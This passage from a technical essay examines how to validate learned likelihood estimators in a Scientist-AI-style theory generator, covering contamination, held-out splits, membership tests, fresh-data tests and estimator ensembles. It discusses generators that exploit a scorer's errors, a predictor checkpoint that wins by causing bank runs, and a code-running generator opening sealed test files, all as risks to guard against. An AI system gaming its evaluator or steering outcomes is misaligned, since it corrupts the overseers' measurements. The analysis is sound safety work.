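Some shortcuts that save computing time bring the bias back. One is to generate theories from all the records, discard most of them, and cross-validate only the finalists, which repeats the mistake in the rain example. Another was used in earlier research on the benchmarks that Cawley and Talbot used. Researchers tuned their classifiers on only the first five of up to 100 partitions of the data, then used the median settings for all of them. On the heart disease data, this lowered one classifier's estimated error from 16.7% to 15.7%. Some of the records used for tuning reappeared in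 later test sets, but Cawley and Talbot found a bias even with entirely separate data. Taking the median had smoothed out the unlucky settings that a user who tunes only once could get. The shortcut helped the least reliable tuning methods most, so it could also rank competing methods incorrectly.

### Five folds are not five independent tests

Developers often estimate the uncertainty of a cross-validation result by dividing the spread of the individual scores by the square root of their number. This treats the scores as independent. In five-fold cross-validation, however, any two training sets share three-quarters of their records, and each record is used for testing once and for training four times. An unusual record can therefore affect the scores in all five folds.

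Let a₁ be the variance of one record's score, a₂ the covariance between two scores in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between scores in different folds. With n records in folds of m, the variance of the average is

a₁/n + a₂(m − 1)/n + a₃(n − m)/n

The usual calculation keeps only the first term. With 100 records in five folds, a correlation of 0.01 between scores makes the true variance almost twice the usual estimate (0.0199a₁ instead of 0.01a₁).

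*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2004), by Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio, who later proposed Scientist AI, proves that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. This is partly because a shared influence moves all the scores together, which looks the same within a single run as a different true average.

The usual cross-validation intervals can be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 records and 1,000 input variables, where intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The researchers propose a method that they also call nested cross-validation, but they use it to measure uncertainty, not to tune settings. It sets aside an outer fold, runs cross-validation on the rest, and compares the resulting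 estimate with the error on the outer fold. After subtracting the part due to the outer fold's own sampling noise, the size of these discrepancies over many random divisions is used to estimate how far a cross-validation estimate typically is from the true error. In further simulations of this problem, the usual intervals missed 28% of the time and the new ones 13%.

With ten folds and the 200 random divisions used in those experiments, the algorithm as written fits 20,000 models. That is feasible for a small regression but not for a theory generator. Other researchers have proved that intervals that need less computation become accurate with enough data, but Bates and colleagues note that the proofs rely on algorithmic stability, which roughly means that removing one record hardly changes the fitted model. A theory generator may well be unstable, because one odd record could lead the search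 to a completely different theory. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), which compares 13 methods on 19 types of data, reports few theoretical guarantees even for specific settings.

A developer who cannot run thousands of fits can at least compare two theory-building procedures on the same folds by taking the difference in their log scores for each record. Earlier work cited by Bates and colleagues finds that comparing two models is in some sense easier than estimating the error of either. If one day's weather is hard for both procedures to predict, for instance, taking the difference largely removes that day's effect. The differences are still correlated across folds, so a narrow lead may not reflect a real advantage. And if all five estimators score the same kind of theory too highly, the folds will show nearly the same lead even though neither procedure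 is better.

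## Keeping validation data out of the estimator's training set

Cross-fitting and nested folds assume that the estimator has not trained on the withheld records it scores. If it has, it can give a record a high probability under any theory, because it can reproduce the memorized outcome instead of predicting it from the theory. Good and bad theories then get almost the same score.

### A hundred memorized days

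Three theories forecast whether each of 100 days will be wet. Each day, the first theory gives either wet or dry a probability of 80%, and the outcome it favors occurs on 80 of the days. The second gives 50% every day. The third swaps the first theory's probabilities for wet and dry. The network estimates every theory's probabilities correctly, except that it returns 0.99 for the actual outcome on any day it has memorized. The table gives total log scores in nats, with the memorized days spread evenly over the first theory's hits and misses.

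| Theory | No days memorized | 90 days memorized | All days memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | −50.0 | −5.9 | −1.0 |
| Always 50% | −69.3 | −7.8 | −1.0 |
| Reversed | −133.2 | −14.2 | −1.0 |

The informative theory's lead over the 50% theory shrinks from 19.3 nats without leakage to 1.9 with 90 memorized days, and then to zero. If its description is ten bits longer, that lowers its log prior by 6.9 nats. It would then win by about 12 nats without leakage, but lose by 5 with 90 memorized days. Leakage therefore favors short theories that explain little, even though it raises every score here.

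Memory distorts the comparison between theories because the network replaces a theory's forecast with the outcome it remembers. If memory instead added the same number of nats to a record's score under every theory, the additions would cancel. The effect could also depend on wording, since a theory that names the weather station might be more likely to trigger the memory than one that mentions only "a town". If the 50% theory named the station and scored −1.0, while the informative theory did not and scored −50.0, the wrong theory would lead by 49 nats. Training a generator on such scores would push it towards naming stations.

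Exact calculation and simulation from a theory's own program do not depend on anything the estimator memorized in training. But many otherwise independent tests still use a neural network, such as the language model that translates a theory or the network that supplies posterior draws, and the same precautions apply to those networks.

### How the records get in

The simplest leak occurs when the training set contains a second copy of a validation record. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. Its reinforcement-learning set contained at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which Olmo 3's developers had reported results. The developers had filtered their data for such overlaps, and have since corrected the error.

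Paraphrases, translations and calculations can carry the same information in a different form. In a 30-day month, for example, the total rainfall and 29 daily readings determine the thirtieth. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a study that used blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure. It also warns against filling in missing values before splitting the data, because the filled-in values then draw on both sides of the split.

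Deleting exact copies may therefore achieve less than it seems to. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete word for word. When they deleted every exact copy of these passages and retrained from scratch, the new models still completed about 40% of them. A stricter filter, which also deleted text sharing shorter runs of tokens, reduced this to about 1%. Many of the passages the models could still complete had near-duplicates in the data, while others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them.

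A developer who starts from a pretrained network also inherits whatever was in its training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, lists three ways for test items to enter a large corpus: web pages quote them, developers build synthetic data from them, and public datasets include them. Bengio and colleagues would avoid inheriting test items this way by not starting their Predictor from a pretrained language model, but using such a model as the generator or translator would bring back the risk.

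Synthetic data can carry information from the validation set into training. In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues say that the inference machine could in principle train entirely on data simulated from the world model's theories. If the generator fitted a theory to the reserved records, that theory's simulations contain information from those records. A theory with one fitted probability of rain passes on a single number, whereas a theory that lists the weather day by day reproduces the validation set in every simulation. A text search would not find the fitted number, so developers need to track which theory produced each synthetic record and which real records shaped that theory.

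Validation records can also influence an estimator that never trains on them. Even a reported score reveals a little about the records used to compute it. If the developer saves 20 versions of the estimator during training and keeps the one with the best validation score, the choice depends partly on accidents in those records. Bengio and colleagues require that such choices use only measurements from the fixed dataset. This keeps the consequences of deployment from influencing training, but it does not separate training records from validation records within the dataset.

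The last route by which validation data can reach the training set is retraining. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations, including the observed effects of the system's own answers, to be added to the dataset for the next training run. Those observations could include a test report that records that a theory failed because it missed the storm of 12 May. The storm would then be in the training set, even if the original weather record were still withheld.

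### Who may read which records

To close these routes, a developer can divide the real records into four sets and decide in advance who may use each.

| Set | Generator | Estimator | People with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator data | Searches for theories that score well on them | Scores them but doesn't train on them | Development team |
| Estimator data | Gets no reward from them | Trains on them | Development team |
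| Validation data | No access | Scores them but doesn't train on them | Evaluators, who report which theory or network to keep |
| Sealed final test | No access | Scores them once, after every choice is final | An outside custodian |

The first two sets are separate, as in double cross-fitting, because a reward computed on the estimator's own training records would be inflated. If an independent scorer runs the final test, the estimator needs no access to the sealed records. A generator that can run code should also not have permission to open the files in the last two sets, since a written policy will not stop it from reading them.

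Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in prediction competitions, impartial third parties prepare the data, and no participant can see the test set before the end. In most scientific work, by contrast, the researcher has the whole dataset while building the model.

Scoring held-out data can leak it if the network runs on someone else's computers. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had to send their new test problems to the companies whose models they were evaluating. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but kept a few finished ones out of the test set as a precaution. If a later model did much better on the problems they sent than on those they kept, that would suggest a leak.

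### Splitting by fact, source or date

Splitting records at random works badly when many of them report the same thing. In the contextualized corpus that LawZero plans, a single storm might appear as a rain-gauge measurement, several newspaper reports and a translation of one of them. Bengio and colleagues rely on this repetition, expecting the Predictor to learn each fact from all the records that the fact helps to explain, across authors and languages. The same ability would let the Predictor reconstruct a held-out record from related ones in the training set.

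If k records report a fact and the developer reserves a random 20% of all records, the probability that a reserved record has at least one companion in training is

1 − 0.2^(k − 1)

This is 80% for two records, 96% for three and 99.97% for six. The developer therefore has to hold out related records together, and how to group them depends on what the test is supposed to show.

| Split by | Records reserved together | What a good score can support | Remaining problem |
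|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | All reports of the same event or claim | Predictions of new facts from familiar sources | Other facts may imply the reserved one |
| Source | Everything from one author, station or hospital | Predictions for new sources | Other sources may report the same facts |
| Date | Events after a cutoff, with training limited to documents written before it | Forecasts of later events | Some documents have wrong dates or later edits |

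Kapoor and Narayanan give examples of train-test splits that do not match the claim being tested. One study aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but its training and test sets contained different images of the same patients. In another case, models that detected pneumonia in one hospital's images did not transfer to another hospital, because the hospitals produced images in slightly different ways.

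Each record of a claim in LawZero's format carries its source, venue and time, so splitting by source or date should be fairly easy. When splitting by date, the developer has to consider when the event happened as well as when someone wrote about it, because a history published in 2026 may describe a storm from 1998. Grouping by fact is harder. Two paraphrases of a claim can appear as different statements, and related facts are hard to separate, since heavy rain leads to a high river and later to insurance claims. If the developer removes everything related to a flood, no evidence remains for predicting it. The developer therefore has to decide which evidence a theory may use, for example by allowing yesterday's river level as evidence for today's flood but excluding next month's insurance claims.

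Related records can help a network predict a reserved fact even when none of them contains it. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems, into two halves of 125. They wrote four reworded versions of each problem in the first half and put these 500 items into a training set of 10,000. Three language models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model trained on clean data getting worse during training. The experiment measured correct answers, not likelihoods under a theory, but a developer who removes only the duplicates of reserved records could see a similar effect.

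Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured a comparable spillover in nats. They inserted scientific papers and other documents into the training of a language model with about a billion parameters. Papers they never inserted still gained 0.042 nats per token on average, and inserting a paper added only 0.023 more. Much of the shared gain may reflect the vocabulary and layout of scientific papers, which a network can legitimately learn. A developer who wants to test a theory on an unfamiliar kind of source would need to keep all sources of that kind out of training.

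### How often contamination distorts results

Leakage was already widespread in science before large language models became common. In the published version of their survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan count 294 affected papers in 17 fields. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex machine-learning models seemed far better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old method. Every paper they reviewed that claimed this advantage contained leakage, and the advantage vanished once they corrected it. They stress that nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers.

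In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models had memorized GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same style and difficulty. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance, and they solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes. Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new set. Models that gave the old problems a higher probability tended to drop more, although this explained only part of the variation (r² = 0.36). The strongest models showed little or no drop, and even a model with a 6% drop solved over half of the new problems, so contamination had exaggerated its ability but did not account for all of it.

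Rewording the test items does not remove the problem. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on rephrased test items matched GPT-4's scores on three popular benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for items that were equivalent to test problems or gave the method for solving them. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the competition site CodeForces. These figures are lower bounds, because the pretraining sample was small and the language model that judged the matches missed some.

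### Filters and membership tests

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for shared runs of words. *K2-Horizon* searched for matching runs of eight tokens and removed matching documents for the 18 benchmarks it reports. It acknowledges that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated items. The search can also flag uncontaminated text, such as a different multiple-choice question with the same answer options.

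When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the equivalent items they had found, the best single method removed 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 11% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP matches. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a newer filter that sends a pair of texts to a language model for judgment if their word overlap reaches 0.5 or their similarity in meaning reaches 0.75. The language-model judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used missed 30% of the CodeForces matches in which a test problem was a special case of a training item, and wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs.

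Correcting scores after training is not a reliable substitute for keeping validation data out of the training set. In one experiment in *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a clean version of the Mistral language model scored 0.287 on a test of truthfulness, and a contaminated version scored 0.890. The correction method TED lowered the contaminated version's score only to 0.785, and another method, ITD, left it unchanged.

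If a network's training data are secret, the developer can try a membership test, which checks the network's outputs for signs that it trained on a given text. A common measure of success is the probability that the test ranks a random training document above a random document the network never saw, where 0.5 is chance. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that even strong tests score below 0.7 in practical settings.

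Banaei and colleagues prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for subject, length and difficulty, chose one document from each pair at random to insert, and reran an official training stage of the model OLMo 2. The original developers had already published a run with the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents, so the comparison was almost ideal. For new documents inserted once, the ranking measure was 0.767. With the threshold set so that 1% of unseen documents were wrongly flagged, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

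At those rates, a developer could not use the test to remove leaked records from the reserved set one by one. If 100 of 10,000 reserved records had leaked, the test would flag about 103 records, and only about 4 of those would be leaks.

A developer can test whether a network was trained on a whole collection of documents. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting such training at a 5% significance level. This requires similar documents that the network has definitely not seen and a nearly identical reference network. If the only reference is the published version from before the final training stage, the test needs 87 pairs. To prepare, a developer could match records in pairs before splitting the data, then choose one record from each pair at random and store it where no system can access it.

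Repeating a document in the training set makes the leak larger and easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure raised a document's log-likelihood by 0.022 nats per token on average, or about 2 nats for a 100-token record. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the 32 they tried, and between four and eight copies were enough to detect most inserted papers. Further training does not reliably remove the effect, since 89% of the average effect remained after the standard post-training that turns the model into an assistant. These figures come from one small model, and larger estimators may memorize more.

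### What a reserve costs

A strict Bayesian could object to holding out any data, because the posterior should take account of all the available evidence. Bengio and colleagues define their target as the posterior given the whole dataset. If the likelihoods are exact, forecasts can also be tested without held-out data, so withholding records only makes the predictions less accurate.

Holding out validation data often does little harm. For a standard theory with k adjustable parameters fitted to n records, uncertainty about the parameters adds about k/(2n) nats to the average log loss per forecast. With ten parameters, cutting 1,000 records to 800 raises this amount from 0.005 to 0.00625 nats. The evidence favoring one theory over another shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of records, so the informative weather theory's lead of 19.3 nats after 100 days would be about 15.4 nats after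 80, still enough to overcome a ten-bit disadvantage in the prior.

The 2025 argument for Scientist AI also implies that developers should be able to hold back some real data for validation. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to need only enough real data to identify the leading theories, with simulations supplying the rest. They suggest that a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle determine the laws of physics.

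Reserving by fact does much more harm for rare subjects. If only five records describe a disease, it may remove all five from training and leave the system with no information about the disease. A random split would have left some of them in training, but the test would have been unfair. The developer can reduce the harm by reserving only some facts on each subject, but if a subject has a single known fact, there is no good way to both train on it and test it fairly.

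I think the objection fails for a system with a learned estimator, because it assumes exact likelihoods, and the estimator's may not be exact. A slightly less accurate posterior whose errors the developer can measure is more useful than a supposedly better one that nobody can check. The loss of accuracy also doesn't have to be permanent.

### Releasing the reserve into training

After the final test, the developer can add the reserved records to the training data. This fits LawZero's plan of training each run on a fixed dataset and enlarging the dataset before the next. Those records can't be reserved again, so the developer needs new ones for the next test.

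Retraining also produces an estimator that the old test did not examine, and the search may settle on a different theory, so a full retraining requires repeating the whole test. The developer could instead leave the theory's structure unchanged and use the released records only to update its parameters by exact calculation, where that is feasible. This would keep the old test result relevant, although the forecasts will still change a little.

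The developer should also fix the conditions for release before seeing any results, so that an embarrassing score can't affect what happens to the records. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM1k, promising to publish it in June 2025, or earlier if three open-source models with different origins reached 95% accuracy.

Comparing the old and new estimators after the release can help detect memorization, because only the new one trained on the reserved records. If both score the same good and bad theories on those records, and the gap between the good and bad theories' scores is much narrower under the new estimator, memorization is a likely cause. An independent scorer can then show which gap is closer to the truth.

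## Tests on data collected after the theory is fixed

Fresh data are the safest replacement for a released reserve, because no network can have trained on a measurement that nobody had yet made.

### Freezing, forecasting and scoring

The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the theory, including its parameters or the exact rule for updating them.
2. Freeze an independent scorer: its code, and the weights and prompts of any network that translates the theory or supplies posterior draws.
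3. Write down the pass rule: which records count, how many to collect (or a sequential stopping rule), which baseline theories to score on the same records, and by how many nats the theory must beat them.
4. Record the forecasts and leave a dated copy of everything with an outside custodian. If a forecast depends on the previous day's weather, deposit the program that will compute it.
5. Have people who have not seen the forecasts collect the data.
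6. Score once, and report the result whatever it is.

The theory built on the lucky weather reading matched 69 of the 100 old days, after a search through 10,000 readings. Suppose it passes if it beats a constant 50% forecast by at least 5 nats over the next 100 days. It then needs at least 66 matches, but it will typically get about 50 and finish 8 nats behind. Its chance of passing by luck is about 1 in 1,100.

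Fresh data prevent any leakage that requires the record to exist during training, including copies, paraphrases, memorized documents and tuning on validation scores. However, a record published after the freeze may still describe an earlier event, and a translator that can search the web, or that its supplier updates during the test, may have access to the outcomes before it produces the forecasts. Some theories can also pass by luck if many are entered. If 10,000 theories make random predictions about whether each of ten fresh days will be wet, about ten of them will get every day right, so the pass rule has to account for all the theories entered.

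New data can be biased toward the theory in a way that old data cannot, because someone who knows the forecast can record a borderline drizzle as "wet" to match it. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that data a theory was built to fit are, other things being equal, more likely to be accurate, because nobody could have manipulated them to support it. Step 5 is meant to recover this advantage for new data.

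### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers say that a theory accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. By this definition, a theory can predict data that existed before it did. Astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit long before general relativity, but many philosophers count it as a prediction because Einstein seems not to have used it to build the theory. Records held back from both the generator and the estimator can therefore count as predicted too.

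Philosophers disagree about whether data support a theory more when the theory predicted them than when it was built to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921, calling the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds provide the extra support, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made first. Colin Howson later gave the example of someone who draws many tickets from an urn and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share in the sample. The sample suggested this hypothesis and also supports it very well.

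The rain example shows how Keynes's position works in Bayesian terms. Suppose the prior is split equally between "rain is unpredictable" and the 10,000 readings taken together. Each reading then has a log prior 9.2 nats lower than that of "rain is unpredictable". The 69 matches give the lucky reading a log-likelihood advantage of at most 7.4 nats, so it remains at least 1.8 nats behind. An exact calculation is therefore enough to reject the theory without new data.

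*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) takes a middle position. It suggests that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which is not a concern if the theorist never used the data. In the rain example, the prior guards against overfitting.

Suppose that an estimator overrates the lucky reading by 3 nats, which puts it 1.2 nats ahead. Hitchcock and Sober wrote about noise in data, but their reasoning extends to a search that fits its scorer's errors. The guard has failed, so the theory's fit to the old records is poor evidence and a fresh test is valuable. On Keynes's view, the old records support the theory as little as before, and the developer has miscalculated. The remedy is to recalculate, and waiting for new data is worthwhile only when the developer has neither an accurate scorer nor an uncontaminated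 old record.

Peter Lipton's argument for prediction applies most closely to the estimator's problem. He distinguishes the support a scientist thinks a theory has from the support it actually has. A scientist who stretches a theory to fit an awkward fact may not notice that this weakens it, so other people can treat after-the-fact fitting as a warning sign. A high estimated likelihood deserves similar suspicion when the theory was found by a long search.

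Patrick Maher argued that successful predictions are evidence about the method that produced a theory. In his example, one person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. The chance of doing that by guessing is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method, and we trust their last prediction much more. Marc Lange replied that this difference in trust disappears if the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, because anyone can then see the pattern. By Maher's reasoning, a run of passes by a generator's frozen theories is evidence about the generator as well as the theories, so it may be worth recording how often they pass.

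A dated deposit also establishes which theories came before the data. *State of the field* (2013), an article on why novel prediction matters, quotes a remark that falsely claiming to have predicted a result would be like fabricating one.

### Choosing observations that separate two theories

Fresh data take time and money to collect, so the developer should collect them where the rival theories' predictions differ. Suppose two theories both predict rain on half of all days, but in one the days are independent, while in the other the weather has a 20% chance of switching from one day to the next. A single reading can't distinguish the theories, since both give it a 50% chance of being wet. Two readings taken close together are more useful, because the theories give different probabilities that the readings will match.

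If the persistent theory is true, its average gain in log score over its rival is

Σ p(outcome | persistent) × log [p(outcome | persistent) / p(outcome | independent)]

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. The table assumes that the pairs are far enough apart not to affect one another.

| Days between the two readings | Chance of a match if independent | Chance of a match if persistent | Average gain per pair (nats) | Pairs needed for an average lead of 5 nats |
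|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.193 | 26 |
| 2 | 50% | 68% | 0.066 | 75 |
| 7 | 50% | 51.4% | 0.0004 | about 12,800 |

A developer who took readings a week apart could collect data for decades without learning which theory is right. Readings from adjacent days can also show that the days are independent. If they really are, the independence theory gains 0.22 nats per pair.

The forecasts in this calculation must come from the theories themselves. The network in the earlier example returned a 70% chance of heads for a theory that implied 30%. If the rival theory does imply 70%, the network's forecasts for the two theories are the same, and the developer would see no reason to flip the coin, even though about 15 flips would give the better theory an average lead of 5 nats. An estimator's mistake can therefore keep the developer from collecting the data that would reveal it.

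Testing only where two theories' predictions differ shows which theory is better, but not whether either is good. To check that too, the developer can reserve some of the fresh readings for conditions chosen at random.

### When the source of the data changes

A sound theory can fail a test on new data because the measurements have become less accurate. Suppose a weather station installs a faulty gauge that reports the wrong result on a quarter of days. The theory gives one outcome an 80% probability each day and used to be right on 80% of days, but now it appears right on only 65%. The table compares its log score over 100 days with those of two baselines: a weather service that gives its forecasts a 90% probability and is right 90% of the time, and a constant 50% forecast.

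| | Old records | Sound theory, faulty gauge | Overfitted theory, working gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory being tested | −50 | −71 | −92 |
| Weather service | −33 | −76 | −33 |
| Always 50% | −69 | −69 | −69 |

The theory scores below the constant forecast in both cases of failure. The constant forecast scores −69 whatever the gauge reports, so its score cannot be used to tell the two cases apart. The weather service's score can, because it collapses only when the gauge is faulty. It falls further than the theory's score because the service makes more confident forecasts, but the same misreporting rate explains both drops. A good baseline therefore has a known record and a score that depends on the same measurements as the theory's.

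Comparing a theory with a baseline can mislead if a change in conditions affects them differently. A drier climate might ruin a soil moisture theory's predictions but leave a simple persistence forecast unaffected. The bad predictions are a real failure if the theory was meant to cover dry years. In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues assume that every future variable shares its causal mechanism with some past one, on the grounds that causal laws do not change over time. Readings from a new type of gauge may not share a mechanism with any past variable, unless the theory derives the gauge's behavior from familiar physics.

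The developer should decide in advance what will void a test, for example a weather-service score below −50. Otherwise the developer could blame a faulty instrument for any unwelcome result. In the 1919 eclipse observations that tested general relativity, astronomers discarded one set of results that seemed to contradict the theory, on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deborah Mayo considers this legitimate, but Hudson argues that there was reason to doubt the explanation.

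Passing a test on fresh data supports a theory only for the conditions that the data include. If severe storms occur on one day in 200, a 100-day test has a 61% chance of containing none, so a theory that forecasts storms very badly could easily pass.

### Theorizer and the papers of late 2025

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has tried a related test on thousands of theories. Its system, Theorizer, retrieves up to 100 papers on a question, extracts the relevant findings, and has a language model write theories from them. Each theory consists of laws with a stated scope and supporting evidence. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) produced 2,856 theories about artificial intelligence and language processing. They compared theories based on the retrieved papers with theories written from the model's memory alone, and prompts for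 accuracy with prompts for novelty.

The generator was GPT-4.1, whose reported training cutoff is June 2024. The retrieved papers ran to June 2025, and the test used papers from July to December 2025. For each law, a language model wrote roughly five predictions and specified what a paper must report to test each one. A search tool found candidate papers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each paper supported a prediction, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The team checked 2,983 laws against 4,554 papers.

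Precision in the table is the share of relevant papers that supported a prediction, averaged over each law's tested predictions and then over laws.

| | Accuracy prompt, memory only | Accuracy prompt, with papers | Novelty prompt, memory only | Novelty prompt, with papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Laws that at least one paper tested | 515 (45%) | 467 (51%) | 34 (4%) | 121 (16%) |
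| Generator's own estimate that its laws hold | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The last row is the closest thing here to a learned estimate of a theory's merit. It was slightly too low for the safer laws and much too high for the novel ones, as one would expect from an estimator that works well on familiar theories and badly on unusual ones. But the comparison is rough, because the estimates cover all the laws and the precision covers only those that some paper tested. Jansen and colleagues also suggest that researchers may not have tested many of the novel predictions.

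If GPT-4.1's reported cutoff is right, it could not have memorized the test papers, but its training data could still have included much of what they found. A paper from July 2025 may repeat an established result or report work that had circulated for months. With the accuracy prompt, a model using only training data more than a year old did almost as well as one with access to the recent literature, which suggests that many of the predictions were easy to get right. Test results could also have leaked in when a model wrote predictions from the laws. If that model had been trained on some of the test papers, it could have turned a vague law into a prediction that matched their findings.

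The team was backtesting on papers that already existed, which amounts to holding out records by date, so these data were also not fresh in the strict sense. Jansen and colleagues note that journals favor positive results, which makes contradictory evidence harder to find. If most published experiments report that the method under study helped, a law stating that nearly everything helps would score well too. Running reversed versions of the laws through the same process would show how much of the 0.90 came from this bias.

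The judging may also have been lenient. One of the team's examples is a law that tutoring systems with several simulated characters engage students more. One prediction concerned the variety of the characters' roles, and a valid test had to measure engagement or social presence, but the judge accepted a paper that varied the number of characters and measured the students' level of thinking. The same paper was the only support for another prediction, and the law received a precision of 1.0. The results apply to one field and to papers that a program can download. In *Theorizer*, its announcement of the system, Ai2 recommends treating the system's theories as a starting point.

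### Fresh tests under LawZero's rules

A developer who runs a fresh test will usually want to keep the network that did best, but LawZero's design restricts this. Under Requirement 3.36 of the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the training objective, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint (a version of the network saved during training) must not reward or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers.

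A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. A Predictor checkpoint that reports 30% without affecting the outcome gets an average log score of −0.61. A second checkpoint publishes a forecast of 95%, frightened depositors withdraw their money, and such banks then fail 95% of the time. This checkpoint gets an average score of −0.20. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the better score would select the one that causes bank runs, despite having asked only for accuracy.

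Sealed forecasts avoid this problem, because an answer that nobody sees has no consequences. On its wording, Requirement 3.36 would therefore let a developer choose checkpoints by a sealed test. Other parts of the design are stricter. Checkpoint selection may use only measurements from the fixed training dataset, and the formal version of consequence invariance also excludes later outcomes. It considers every relabeling σ of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and requires the training objective J to treat a Predictor Q and its relabeled version alike:

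J(Q) = J(σQ)

Swapping heads and tails for a future fair coin is one such relabeling. If the coin then lands heads and the developer adds the log score for that flip to J, a Predictor that favored heads does better than its mirror image, and the equality fails. Once the flip is in the dataset of a new training run, it is legitimate evidence, because it counts as part of the past, which σ must leave unchanged.

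Together, these rules imply the following:

| Use of the fresh result | Forecasts sealed until scoring | Forecasts released before the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the Predictor's accuracy | Permitted | Permitted, but the forecasts may have influenced the outcomes |
| Choosing a checkpoint from the current run | Not permitted, because the outcomes lie outside the fixed dataset | Not permitted, and also rewards influence |
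| Blocking the Predictor's use | Permitted if the criterion is explicit and audited | Doubtful if it becomes a way of choosing the next Predictor |
| Adding the outcomes to the dataset for a new run | Permitted | Permitted, as ordinary observations |

The entry on blocking a Predictor depends on Requirement 5.19, a separate rule that lets the software around the Predictor decide what to release by explicit, audited criteria. The rule's examples include fixed sets of evaluation questions, and a sealed test with a written pass rule seems close enough to qualify. But a developer who trained 20 Predictors and released the first to pass would be using the test to select among them. Discarding a single theory that the Explainer proposed is easier to reconcile with the rules, provided that the surrounding software discards it and the test result is not used to train the Predictor or the Explainer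 in the current run.

A developer who finds an exploiting theory therefore has to add the new records to the dataset, retrain the Predictor, and wait for more fresh data to test the result. They cannot repair the Predictor by going back to a checkpoint that did better on the new records.

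## Disagreement among independently trained estimators

Collecting fresh data can take months. In the meantime, a developer can train several estimators separately, let the generator search with only one of them, and check whether the others also give the resulting theory a high score. A theory that scores well because of one estimator's mistakes should score lower on the rest. The test is quick, but it misses any mistake that all the estimators make.

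### Rescoring the winner

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train estimator A, which will guide the search, and several others that differ from it in random seed, training data, architecture or pretraining run.
2. Run the search with A's scores alone.
3. Rescore the leading theories with the other estimators, on the same records.
4. Subtract the average of the other scores from A's score to get each theory's gap.
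5. Compute the same gap for a reference group of theories that nobody selected by score, and flag any leading theory whose gap exceeds nearly all of theirs.

With a single other estimator, B, the gap is

(true log-likelihood + A's error) − (true log-likelihood + B's error) = A's error − B's error

The true log-likelihood and overfitting both cancel in the difference between the estimators' scores, so the developer doesn't need to know the true log-likelihood but still needs held-out records to detect overfitting.

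### Shared and individual error

Each estimator's error on a theory can be divided into a part that all the estimators share and a part that is independent for each one. Only the independent part produces a gap between their estimates. For example, if every network returns the familiar 70% for the coin theory that implies 30%, the gap is zero.

The correlation ρ between two estimators' errors is the variance of the shared part divided by the total variance. In the example of 10,000 equally good theories, the top-ranked theory had an expected error of 11.6 nats. B's expected error on that theory is ρ × 11.6, so

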